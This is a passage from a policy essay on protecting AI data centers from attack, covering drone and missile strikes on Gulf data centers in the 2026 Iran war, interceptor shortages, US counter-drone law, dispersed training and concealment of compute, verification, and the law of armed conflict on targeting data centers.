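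On March 1, during the 2026 war, the United Arab Emirates' defense ministry said it had detected 541 Iranian drones since the previous day and destroyed 506, or 93.5 percent (Aletihad 2026). Drones hit two of Amazon's data centers in the country that morning. Later ministry figures in Defence Leaders show 1,359 of 1,440 drones destroyed, or 94 percent. Defenders also destroyed 233 of 253 ballistic missiles, and only two of the rest hit land.

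By the ceasefire on April 8, the UAE had intercepted 2,256 drones, according to official figures cited by the Elrom Center at Tel Aviv University. If the interception rate stayed at 94 percent, more than 130 others got through. Outsiders could not fully check these figures during the war, and a national average may not show how well any one data center was protected. Even military sites were hit, with more than 115 strikes by Iran or its allies damaging 26 bases and other sites with American equipment through August, according to an Associated Press analysis cited in Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026).

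### Cheap drones and scarce interceptors

A Shahed-136 costs about $50,000 to produce, while a Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). A raid by 100 Shaheds would cost Iran $5 million, and firing one Patriot at each would cost the defender $400 million.

The comparison understates the value of defense because it leaves out the damage that each interceptor prevents. Spending $4 million to save a building that holds billions of dollars' worth of chips is clearly worthwhile. The bigger problem is that too few interceptors are available to buy.

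Before the war with Iran, the United States had 2,330 of its newest Patriot interceptors. Small Wars Journal (2026) estimates that the country used between 1,060 and 1,430 of them and that new ones take about three and a half years to deliver. By late July the United States had used about 65 percent of its Patriot stock and had fewer than 1,000 interceptors left, according to a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) estimate reported in Army Times (2026). Its stock of longer-range THAAD interceptors had fallen by about 38 percent. CSIS's *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory* reports that the Pentagon bought an average of nearly 270 of the newest Patriot interceptors a year in the decade to 2024. Lockheed Martin, which makes them, is increasing production.

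The Gulf states also ran low on interceptors. Fox News reports that the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, estimated during the war that the UAE and Kuwait had used about 75 percent of their Patriot missiles and Bahrain up to 87 percent. According to Janes, Iran fired an average of 9.3 ballistic missiles a day at the UAE between the third day of the war and March 17. Firing two interceptors at each missile would have used up an average year of American purchases in about two weeks.

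Data centers compete for interceptor missiles with air bases, cities, refineries and water plants. Jesse Marks, quoted by Jones, argues that data centers are no more vulnerable to ballistic missiles than refineries or desalination plants, which Gulf states have long defended. For him, the question is whether governments include data centers in the same defenses. That would be easiest where data centers are close to the other sites. Moving a battery to a remote campus would leave something else less protected, and a desert state would probably defend its drinking water first. Building campuses far from cities, as Hendrycks and colleagues advise, would put them beyond many of the cities' defenses.

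American planners may soon face the same choice. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute, expect that much economic activity could come to depend on a few dozen very large campuses. They think planners will have to consider how to protect the campuses from sabotage, cyberattack and conventional strikes.

Cheaper interceptors would ease the shortage of interceptors against drones, though not against ballistic missiles. Broad Horizon reports that Ukrainian interceptor drones cost $1,000 to $2,500 each and account for more than 70 percent of the Shaheds shot down. Broad Horizon is a weak source for so large a share, but if the prices are roughly right, a defender could send several interceptors at every Shahed and still spend less than the attacker.

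### Who may stop a drone in the United States

The owner of an American data center generally may not stop a hostile drone. Federal law counts a drone as an aircraft, so shooting one down can be a crime, and Section 333 of the Communications Act forbids interference with licensed radio signals. In 2018, Congress gave the Justice and Homeland Security departments power to disable threatening drones, as the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) explains.

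The SAFER SKIES Act, which became law on December 18, 2025, extended similar powers to state and local police and prison agencies, which may use them to protect critical infrastructure, among other things. The agencies must complete federal training and use approved equipment. Under interim rules issued in July 2026, they must also determine that a drone poses a credible threat, respond in proportion and notify the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) within five minutes of activating a system to stop it. Police can get a standing plan for a critical site approved for up to a year at a time.

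Few officers can use these powers yet. By July 1 the FBI had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies at its counter-drone center in Huntsville, Alabama. In *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice*, a filing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw and Roberti (2026) call the reliance on one training site an unnecessary bottleneck.

Police also need permission from the Federal Communications Commission to jam drones. The agency granted a nationwide authorization on July 2, but it lasts only 180 days, until late December. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade group, has asked the agency to reconsider, arguing that Congress did not exempt police from Section 333, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026).

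Private security teams gained no such powers. Guidepost Solutions' *Navigating the SAFER SKIES Act* lists data centers among the sites whose owners still may not jam drones. A bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in April would let trained staff disable or destroy drones at sites that the Department of Homeland Security considers high-risk. CBS News' *Sen. Tom Cotton pushes bill to allow drones to be stopped* reports that the bill would provide $250 million over five years for equipment. The department would have to count nuclear plants and important parts of the power grid as high-risk, but could leave out data centers. A House member introduced the companion bill, U.S. Congress' *Critical Infrastructure Airspace Defense Act* (2026), in June. AAAE's *Drone Mitigation Authorities Included for State and Local Law Enforcement* says that a federal report on whether infrastructure owners need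 such powers is due in December 2026, a year after SAFER SKIES became law.

In May the FAA proposed letting owners of sites in 16 sectors, including information technology, apply for restrictions on drone flights over them, according to Venable's *FAA Releases Section 2209 Proposed Rule on Drone Flight Restrictions* (2026). A restriction would make it easier to recognize and prosecute careless pilots, but a determined attacker would ignore it.

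The armed forces have more powerful options, but some early uses went badly. Border officials fired a borrowed military laser near El Paso without adequately informing the FAA, which closed the airspace around a nearby airport for hours. Weeks later, military personnel shot down a border agency's drone by mistake. Federal authorities had still approved lasers for critical facilities by August, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon wants to deploy lasers, other counter drone tech in US* (2026). In November five federal departments signed an agreement on testing and using counter-drone technology but did not publish its text, DefenseScoop reports.

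These restrictions matter most in peacetime, when a saboteur could launch a few drones from nearby without warning. In a war, the military could shoot down enemy drones over American territory if it had the right weapons close enough. Forbes reports that rules in the Middle East are more favorable to private companies that want to jam or intercept drones.

### How hardening affects the incentive to attack

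In the earlier example, attacking country A stops being worthwhile once A's expected loss falls below 40 percent of its compute. To reach that threshold by protecting only its large site, A would have to cut each weapon's chance of success there from 70 to about 23 percent. With the same defenses, A would expect to lose about three-quarters of its compute if it faced ten weapons instead of four. Hardening therefore deters best when the attacker can use only a few weapons. It should help an American campus against Chinese conventional weapons more than it helps a Gulf campus against thousands of Iranian drones.

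A rival may also read hardening as preparation for a bid for dominance. American and Soviet strategists had a similar argument about missile defense. In September 1967, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara warned that if the United States built a heavy defense against Soviet missiles, the Soviet Union would build enough more missiles to overcome it. Critics also feared that a defended country might be tempted to strike first, since its defenses would have to stop only the few enemy missiles that survived the strike. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 accordingly limited each side to two defended areas with 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol cut the limit to one area.

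Misreading a defense could have large consequences. In the 1960s the Soviet Union built a network of missiles, designed to shoot down aircraft, that Americans called the Tallinn system. Some American analysts thought it might be able to stop ballistic missiles, and that concern strengthened the case for putting several warheads on each American missile.

The strategist Donald Brennan rejected the case against missile defense, arguing in 1969 that a government should care more about saving its own citizens than about being able to kill the enemy's. Limiting defenses also failed to end the arms race, since the United States and the Soviet Union both had far more strategic warheads in the mid-1980s than in 1972, when they agreed to the limits.

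In 1985 Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, argued that a defense was worth building only if it could survive an attack and if strengthening it cost less than adding weapons to overcome it. Patriot missiles clearly fail the cost test against Shahed drones, while interceptor drones at Ukrainian prices might pass.

During the Cold War, neither superpower attacked the other to stop it from completing its missile defenses. Both built more weapons instead. A rival might likewise respond to hardened data centers by buying more drones or relying more on hackers, rather than striking before the work is finished. The Cold War is limited evidence for this, however, because attacking missile defenses would have risked nuclear war, and leaders might consider a strike on a data center much less dangerous.

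Many strategists who opposed defending cities were willing to defend missile silos. Protected silos made a state more confident that it could retaliate, without preventing its rival from retaliating too. The United States placed the interceptors it was allowed under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty near missile silos in North Dakota.

Whether a defended data center is more like a defended city or a defended silo depends on what AI can do. If superintelligence would let its owner disarm everyone else, as Hendrycks and Khoja fear, attacking data centers might be a rival's last way to protect itself, so defending them would be as threatening as defending cities. If nuclear forces would survive, as Fearon expects, the rival would still have its main protection, and hardening data centers, like hardening silos, would mostly remove a tempting target. Mazarr's proposal for a more resilient AI sector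 fits the second view.

Some forms of hardening should also look less threatening than others. Nets, drone detectors and interceptor drones have an obvious purpose after the strikes of 2026, and they would not stop a great power's ballistic missiles. But they could make the threat of sabotage more one-sided. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with drones it had smuggled into the country and launched from trucks. Covert attacks like this are among China's few physical options against the American mainland, so drone defenses would reduce China's options more than America's.

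If a government buried a large training campus deep underground, it would be harder to explain this as protection against drones only, and satellites would probably detect the excavation years before the campus opened. But Russia and the UAE are both considering underground data centers after attacks, so the government could plausibly claim the same defensive motive.

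## Dispersing and hiding compute

A state that cannot protect a large campus can spread its compute over many sites, so that losing one matters less, or try to hide it from its rival. Companies can easily serve users from many sites, but they have usually trained their largest models at a single site.

### Why training has favored one site

During training, each group of chips processes its own share of a batch of text and calculates how to change the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The groups then average their results and update the model before starting the next batch, so if one group is late, all the others wait.

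Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examines what training a model across distant sites would require. It describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run at 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometers of dedicated optical fiber. Each batch would take about 4.8 seconds, so the sites would have to exchange results about 1.8 million times in 100 days.

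A signal would cross the whole network in 24 milliseconds, so distance would be a minor obstacle. The volume of data would be a bigger one, because exchanging updates for a model with 72 trillion parameters in a quarter of a second would require each link to have 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that the network would still cost $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers, and would lengthen training by at most 5 percent.

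Companies have already tried splitting training across distant sites on a smaller scale. Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis as saying that Microsoft has signed deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centers with fiber. But Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses until they need more than about 10 gigawatts, eight times what Colossus 2 draws now. They would then split a training run mainly because no single site could supply enough electricity, not because they feared an attack.

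### Synchronizing less often

Sites without such a network can still train together if they exchange results less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model on up to 500 batches before the sites combine their changes, so they send about 500 times less data. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, making the combined update less accurate. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute. If that trend continued, 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as one site to train an equally good model.

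The original version of DiLoCo makes every site wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, April 2026) describes a version that avoids this delay. A central program combines updates from whichever groups of chips are ready, and a group that has failed can rejoin later with a current copy of the model. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, the system spent 88 percent of its time on useful work when the chips were split into eight independent groups, compared with 58 percent for the best conventional method.

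*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that training a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions required links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centers can supply. Models trained with the new method scored 64.1 percent on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4 percent for conventionally trained models. Because benchmark scores rise slowly as compute increases, even this small difference could reflect a noticeable loss of efficiency.

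These tests were far smaller than the training of a leading model. One of the largest used a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) to train a model with 5 billion parameters. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, Grok 4 took about 17,000 times as much computing. Douillard and colleagues find that their method compares better with conventional training as models grow, which is encouraging, but the difference in scale is still very large. Bad connections could also be a problem, because *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) warns that training with the original method can become unstable if the sites ignore failed exchanges.

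Volunteers and small companies have trained models over the ordinary internet. For INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, the participants' machines worked separately for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent seven minutes exchanging results. By late 2025, the largest such projects had used about a thousandth of the compute used to train a leading model. Epoch AI doubts that they will gather enough chips to catch up this decade, but a government that already owned the chips would not need to gather them.

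The shift toward reinforcement learning also makes dispersal easier. In this method, a model generates many attempts at a problem, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Generating attempts is a form of inference, so scattered sites can do it with little coordination. In one such project, INTELLECT-2, the chips generating attempts did four times as much computing as those updating the model.

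### What dispersal protects and what it costs

Suppose a developer can train a model at one site or at eight equal ones, and a rival has the four weapons from the earlier example, each with a 70 percent chance of success. An attack at the start of training would almost certainly disable the single site, while the eight sites would keep 65 percent of their capacity on average. But if dispersal wastes a third of the training compute, whether or not anyone attacks, eight sites would produce more training on average only when the chance of an attack is above 44 percent. If the loss is just 5 percent, as in Epoch AI's linked campuses, the threshold falls to about 7 percent. Dispersal also makes an attack less tempting, a benefit this calculation leaves out.

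When linked campuses must exchange results after every batch, the failure of any one stops them all, a weakness that sites using the newer DiLoCo method largely avoid. If 23 linked sites each worked 99 percent of the time and failed independently, all 23 would be working together only 79 percent of the time. An attacker could interrupt training by disabling any one site, though the developer could restart with the rest. The 23 sites in Epoch AI's example also share the eastern American grid, so a widespread blackout could stop many of them at once.

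Dispersal protects the trained model very well against destruction, because with DiLoCo every site holds a complete copy. It also gives thieves more places to steal one. If each of eight sites independently has a 5 percent chance of having its copy stolen, the chance of at least one theft is 34 percent. Pluralis Research, a company that trains models over the internet, divides the parameters among participants so that none needs to hold them all. This could make theft harder, but the participants have to exchange data throughout the calculation.

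A state can also put copies and spare capacity abroad, as Ukraine did, but the owner would have to trust the host government with the model. The United States and China would probably be reluctant to trust another government with their best models.

### What reveals a data center

Dispersing compute across several sites does not necessarily hide it. The sites in Epoch AI's example would each draw 300 to 800 megawatts, and a rival's satellites could see them all. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data center must be before outsiders can no longer find it. The clearest sign of a data center is its cooling equipment, which becomes less distinctive as the site shrinks.

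| Computing capacity (H100-equivalents) | Approximate power | Cooling equipment visible from outside | Sites needed to hold one million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | 10 |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for so small a building | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those at hospitals and hotels | 1,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a shipping container | 10,000 |

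The researcher Joshua Clymer wrote a program to recognize data centers in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten base their threshold of about 10,000 H100-equivalents on that one analysis, and they note that intelligence agencies may do better.

Electricity records can reveal a data center because it draws nearly constant power day and night. But some factories and cryptocurrency mines also do, and a government hiding a site would not share its utility's records. A rival could still look for new power lines and substations. Construction also gives the rival a chance to spot the site, as it did for Epoch AI at Horinger.

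Investigators can also track the chips themselves. Epoch AI attributes 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025 to known companies. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for worldwide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips instead of data centers, because a state that already had the chips could probably hide them in clusters of 5,000.

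Data centers need many other specialized parts, so suppliers' records may expose a hidden data center, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Whistleblowers among the employees may also expose it, and they could help expose even a program spread over many small sites, which satellites would probably miss.

Hiding what a known site does is easier than hiding the site itself. Satellites can show that a campus is running but not whether it is serving customers or training a new model. A state could also install more chips at a declared site than it reported. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests that inspectors compare buildings with their declared designs to find secret rooms.

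### How much compute a state could hide

Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think a site at the top of that range would be hard to hide. Investigators might fail to trace about a million chips, which puts a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The true maximum is probably much lower, because those chips are unlikely to belong to one owner.

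A hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would hold about 3 percent of the compute China is expected to have at the end of 2026, and about 0.3 percent of America's. Concealment could therefore protect a particular project but not most of either country's compute. No state could expect to hide a gigawatt campus above ground.

Putting a site underground or underwater would hide the building. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could run 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed, but at a cost that would make sense only if secrecy were its main aim. Satellites would be most likely to detect the site during construction or maintenance, through images of fabrication yards and cable-laying ships. An underground site would be much easier to maintain, and its builders could disguise the digging as mining or civil engineering. But it might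 be easier to find once running, because it would still have to get rid of its heat.

Published estimates are vaguer about how long a state could keep such a site secret, but the time needed to train a model there is easier to estimate. If the chips ran at 30 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, 100,000 H100s could repeat the training of Grok 4 in a little over six months. Twenty hidden clusters of 5,000 chips would need almost a year if they used DiLoCo and lost efficiency at the rate Epoch AI describes. Colossus 2 could repeat the training in about two weeks. A secret program of this size could reproduce a leading model from 2025, but it would struggle to overtake a rival that trained openly on far more chips.

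Keeping many sites secret is also hard. If each of 20 sites had a 5 percent chance of discovery in a year, the chance that a rival would find at least one would be 64 percent. Finding one site might not lead the rival to the others, but it would show that a hidden program existed.

MIRI, which has proposed an international halt to the development of superintelligence, expects a combination of supplier audits, satellites, inspections and whistleblowers to make large projects hard to hide. It is probably right about projects that need hundreds of thousands of chips. But Koopmanschap and Barten warn that better algorithms may reduce the compute needed for dangerous capabilities. If a few thousand chips became enough, satellites and power records would be of little use for finding covert projects.

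### The observability problem

MAIM requires each state to judge how close its rival is to superintelligence, as well as find its data centers. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers that states are likely to get this judgment wrong. Chips and data centers are easy to count, but new algorithms can matter as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had developed for much less money than comparable American models, and senior American officials said they were surprised.

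A state can misread the evidence in either direction. Arnold imagines the United States seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud service, mistaking this for a superintelligence project, and sabotaging it. The United States could also miss a breakthrough until it was too late. He also expects many laboratories at scattered sites to take part, which would leave intelligence agencies with too much to watch. If progress came in sudden jumps, they might not have time to confirm what they had found.

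Arnold thinks China currently finds it easier to spy on its rival, because American laboratories have weak security and the United States is an open society. Chinese companies partly offset this advantage by publishing many of their models, but those are finished models and don't reveal what the companies are training now. Under MAIM, the two sides could therefore be unequal in what they can see as well as in what they can destroy.

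Hendrycks and Khoja, who see poor visibility as a danger of any AI race, reply that leading AI projects need data centers too large and hot to bury easily. They also expect fully automated AI research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond.

They are right that a state could hardly hide a leading project's largest data centers today. That answers only part of Arnold's objection, because a rival that can see a data center may still not know whether it is being used to serve customers or to automate AI research. The original MAIM paper suggests that AI-assisted inspection could help in the "far future," when AI development is less centralized. Arnold objects that these tools do not exist yet and might arrive too late. DeepMind's results with dispersed training strengthen his case, but only slightly until someone repeats them at a far larger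 scale.

### How concealment changes the incentive to attack

In the earlier example, a rival expected to gain 34 units and lose 20 by attacking country A. If A could hide its large site, the attack would disable only 28 percent of A's compute. The rival would then gain only 14 units, less than the 20 it would lose, so it would do better not to attack.

But the rival may also become more suspicious. Its benefit of 50 assumed a 40 percent chance that A's project was dangerous, and that fully delaying a dangerous project would be worth 125. If the rival learns that A has hidden a large site and raises its estimate of that chance to 60 percent, the benefit of a full delay rises to 75. Attacking the sites it can still find then yields 21, slightly more than the cost. Concealment prevents the attack if the rival's estimate stays below 57 percent, the point at which the attack's benefit equals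 its cost.

This assumes that attacking the visible sites would delay the work the rival fears, but an attack may achieve very little if that work is at the hidden site. The rival could then threaten wider punishment, try to cut off A's supply of chips, or attack A's armed forces before the project finished. If concealment made a strike on data centers pointless, it could make a larger war more likely, as Hendrycks and Khoja fear in Russia's case.

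A rival that notices A hiding its chips may attack while it still knows where they are, just as it might attack before A finished dispersing them. If the rival notices nothing, it has no such reason to hurry, but the hidden site does not deter it either, because the rival may think the visible sites are all A has and expect an attack to succeed.

Missile submarines avoid this problem because their existence is public and only their positions are secret. An enemy knows it cannot destroy them all and knows roughly what they are for. A government could similarly announce that it kept reserve compute at secret locations. The announcement would be more believable if the reserve were too small for a bid for dominance and the government's large training sites stayed in view.

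Concealment is most likely to prevent an attack if the state finishes hiding its chips before a crisis and the rival believes they are a reserve. It is most likely to hasten an attack if the rival sees the chips being hidden, already fears a sudden breakthrough, and thinks a small amount of compute could produce one. At present neither country can hide more than a small part of its compute, so a secret site would add little protection but could cause much suspicion.

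### Can the more exposed side afford transparency?

A state could try to reassure its rival by disclosing the locations, sizes and uses of its data centers, but that disclosure would also serve as a list of targets. Iran used much less information to make a threat when it released a video with a map of the supposed site of Stargate UAE.

The harm from disclosure depends on what the rival already knows and how many weapons it has. Suppose a country has ten equal sites and its rival knows the locations of five. With four weapons, the rival would expect to disable 28 percent of the country's compute whether or not it learned about the other five. With ten weapons, disclosure would raise the expected loss from about 46 percent to 70 percent. An attack would then be worthwhile unless disclosure also lowered the rival's estimate of the danger from 40 percent to under 23 percent.

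A country therefore gives up almost nothing by admitting where a gigawatt campus is, because satellite images already show it. Disclosing how the campus is used could reassure a rival more than disclosing its location, and help an attacker less. Koopmanschap and Barten list several ways to check use, including measuring a site's power and network traffic and rerunning samples of its declared work. But if these checks revealed which campus was training a country's most important model, an attacker would know which one to strike. Arnold adds that the access needed to monitor a project could help a rival steal its secrets.

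Some verification plans would also make a country more exposed by design. Koopmanschap and Barten's preferred system gathers all AI chips into facilities where inspectors can monitor them and the operator can cut the power from a single point. That would make cheating easier to detect but undo much of the protection that dispersal provides. Their analysis does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's compliance.

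The United States could safely disclose more than China, because its largest sites are already public knowledge and few Chinese conventional weapons can reach them. China would be giving new information about its smaller sites to a country whose bombers could strike them. The Soviet Union accepted a similar risk in the 1991 START treaty, under which the two superpowers told each other where their missile silos were. But both had submarines that would survive an attack on the silos, and China has no comparable reserve of compute. China does have nuclear forces, and if its leaders trusted those to prevent an attack on the mainland, they might accept more openness about data centers.

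## Legal limits and agreements on attacking data centers

A state that tells its rival where its data centers are has to trust the rival not to attack them. The law of armed conflict already forbids some of these attacks, and states could agree to forbid more.

### When the law permits an attack

In war, a state may attack only military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying or disabling it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. This test comes from Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Iran have not ratified the protocol. But according to CCDCOE's *Military objectives*, an entry in an online legal reference work, the Red Cross considers the definition customary law, which binds states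 even if they have not ratified the treaty.

A data center that stores intelligence or runs targeting software for an army at war could pass both parts of the test. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia* cites the legal scholar Kubo Mačák, who says that hosting propaganda accounts or bot networks would not be enough. In Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, Michael Schmitt explains that also serving civilians does not protect a site that passes, but that a distant connection to the military does not make a site a target.

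The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* argues that lawyers must assess a data center's buildings, servers and data separately, because the center is not a single object. On that view, a whole campus does not become a target because an army rents one hall. But an attacker can rarely tell which machines the army is using, because cloud software moves work between them. A missile that hits the shared cooling plant also shuts down every hall.

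Even an attack on a military objective is unlawful if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage are excessive compared with the military advantage. The International Criminal Court applied this rule of proportionality in 2024, when it issued arrest warrants for two senior Russians over strikes on Ukraine's power grid. According to The Independent's *Ukraine says Russia is illegally targeting the power grid*, the judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the expected civilian harm would have been clearly excessive even at sites that may have been military objectives. A conviction would require a higher standard of proof.

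Proportionality is harder to judge for data centers, where most of the harm comes from lost services. An injury counts if the attacker could have foreseen it, but a failed taxi order counts for little or nothing. DIESL's *Data centre warfare* (2026), from a research group at Aalto University and the University of Oxford, reports that the Yandex outages affected glucose monitors. CCDCOE notes that lawyers also disagree about whether an operation that only alters data is an "attack". If it is not, these rules would not cover a hacker who erased a training run without damaging any machines.

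A preventive strike in peacetime must also comply with the United Nations Charter, which forbids the use of force except in self-defense or with the Security Council's approval. Many governments accept self-defense against an imminent attack, but few accept it against a danger that may be years away. An unfinished AI model would rarely amount to an imminent attack, so most of the physical strikes that MAIM threatens would be illegal, even against data centers that would be lawful targets in wartime.

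### The Russian and Ukrainian justifications

Russia struck a data center in Kyiv and said that Ukrainian military intelligence used it. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, answered that such sites are civilian and carry warnings of incoming missiles, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation*. Ukraine's strikes on Yandex were meant to disrupt military planning and communications, according to a Politico report that UA.News summarizes.

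Milanovic and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers as Military Objectives*, examine four legal questions that the two campaigns raise. ANNA News, a pro-Kremlin outlet with an interest in stressing criticism of Ukraine, reports their view that Ukraine's strikes may have been unlawful because Ukraine had not confirmed any military use of the sites. The lack of published evidence doesn't settle whether the strikes were lawful, because legality depends on what the attacker reasonably believed, and Ukraine may have intelligence it has not released.

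Russia's claim also needs evidence, and it could justify only the strike on the site it concerns. The Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* explains that Schmitt's approach requires judging each target separately and does not count economic gain as military advantage. Yandex's importance to the Russian economy would therefore not make its data centers lawful targets, and military use of the Vladimir site would not justify a strike on the Sasovo site.

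Other experts disagree about when data centers are lawful targets. Joseph Jarnecki of RUSI thinks the strikes on Yandex were probably unlawful, according to UA.News. The digital-rights group SMEX argues that data centers should never be lawful targets. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, told The Intercept (2026) that a data center is a lawful target if it supports the Pentagon's main cloud contract. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share that contract, so under his view some of their commercial sites could be lawful targets in a war.

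Lawfare reports that Iran made a similar argument about Amazon's data centers in the Gulf, claiming that the American military used them for intelligence analysis and war simulations. A legal analysis in Just Security finds that public reporting does not establish whether any military used them.

The United States has long defended a broad definition of a military objective, which includes industries that sustain an enemy's war effort, but most other governments reject it. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Oil Infrastructure and the “War-Sustaining” Debate* discusses this dispute in the case of Russian refineries. If the broad definition extended to cloud companies that help pay for a war, the United States would have the most to lose, because it has most of the world's compute.

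The law also limits retaliation in kind. Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, which both Russia and Ukraine have ratified, bans reprisals against civilian objects. If a Yandex site was civilian, Russia's earlier strikes on Kyiv did not make it a lawful target. Russia has also used the other side's earlier attacks as an excuse. Lieber Institute's *Reprisals in International Humanitarian Law* (2023) quotes Putin asking "But who started it?" in defense of attacks on Ukraine's power grid.

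A victim that obeys this ban can threaten only enemy data centers that are themselves military objectives, which weakens its deterrent. The United States has not accepted the ban, partly for that reason. In *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, the historian Phillips OBrien (2026) expects states to treat data centers as legitimate targets from now on, and to attack them even in conflicts short of war.

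### Why the exposed side may have to pay for a ban

Suppose countries A and B from the earlier example would otherwise each attack the other's data centers once, with four weapons. Each values its own compute at 50 and a full delay of the other's at 50.

| Country | Gain from delaying the rival | Compute lost | Other losses | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (concentrated) | 14 | 34 | 6 | −26 |
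| B (dispersed) | 34 | 14 | 6 | +14 |

A ban on these attacks would leave A 26 units better off and B 14 units worse off. B has no reason to sign without a concession, but it would accept one worth more than 14 units to it, and A would still gain if it lost less than 26 units by making the concession. If the two were equally exposed, each would lose 6 units in an exchange of attacks, so both would gain from signing without any concession.

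In return for the ban, A could limit its AI project and let inspectors confirm the limit. If this halved the value that B placed on delaying A, B would gain about 17 from attacking and lose 20, so it would give up nothing by signing. But the limit and inspections would have to last as long as the ban. If A could later expel the inspectors and resume the project from a stronger position, B would face the commitment problem that Fearon described.

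The less exposed side could also ask for a concession on something other than data centers. Russia's data centers are more exposed than Ukraine's, as DIESL also concludes, so a ban on striking data centers would help Russia more. In return, Ukraine could ask for an end to attacks on its power grid, since it suffers more than Russia from such attacks. The quick collapse of the energy ceasefires in 2026 suggests that such a bargain would be fragile.

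The less exposed side might still want a ban if it expected its own exposure to grow, or feared that other states would copy its attacks. Lokker and Moyer argue in Inkstick that blurring the line between civilian and military targets sets a dangerous precedent for future wars. That should concern the United States, whose companies are building data centers in the Gulf.

### The India-Pakistan pledge

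On December 31, 1988, India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations or help anyone else to do so. Pakistan had feared that India would bomb its uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta, as Israel had bombed Osirak. India had the stronger air force but also had reason to sign. Pakistani aircraft could reach Indian nuclear sites, including one on the edge of Mumbai, where damage to a reactor could spread radioactive material over the city.

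India and Pakistan have an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and every January 1 since 1992 they have exchanged lists of these sites with their coordinates. The exchanges continued through the Kargil war of 1999 and after the fighting of May 2025, and neither country is known to have attacked a listed site. The agreement has no inspectors or penalties, and each side reportedly left an enrichment plant off its first list.

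The United States and China could make a similar pledge about large AI campuses. Listing sites that satellites already show would reveal little, and each country could leave its smaller sites off the list. But a destroyed data center does not spread radiation, so the less exposed side would lack India's strongest reason for signing.

Which country is less exposed depends on the weapon, so the two could in principle trade limits on attacks. The United States would give up the option of bombing Chinese data centers, a threat that China can hardly match with conventional weapons. China would give up cyberattacks and sabotage against American data centers, which are more vulnerable to them.

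The two countries would be much less equal in their ability to detect violations. China would know at once if American missiles hit a campus, but the United States might need weeks to work out whether a transformer had failed by accident, and longer to prove who was responsible. American negotiators would therefore get a promise that was much harder to check than the one they gave. They might also ask China to withdraw its hackers from American utilities. The utilities could search their networks for intruders, but finding none would not prove that all had left.

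China would have another reason to hesitate before agreeing not to attack data centers. If its leaders came to fear an American superintelligence, covert sabotage would be one of their few ways to delay it without starting a war. They would probably want some limit on American AI projects before giving up that option.

### The ABM Treaty and shared vulnerability

A non-attack pledge forbids states to exploit a vulnerability. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 instead required the superpowers to stay vulnerable by limiting their missile defenses. MAIM's logic suggests a similar treaty for AI, which could limit the air defenses around large training campuses or forbid states to bury them.

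The superpowers started from different positions in 1972 too. The Soviet Union was adding offensive missiles quickly and initially wanted a treaty on defenses alone. The United States insisted on linking limits on defenses to limits on offensive missiles. They signed the ABM Treaty and a five-year freeze on the number of missile launchers on the same day, so each side got a limit on something that worried it.

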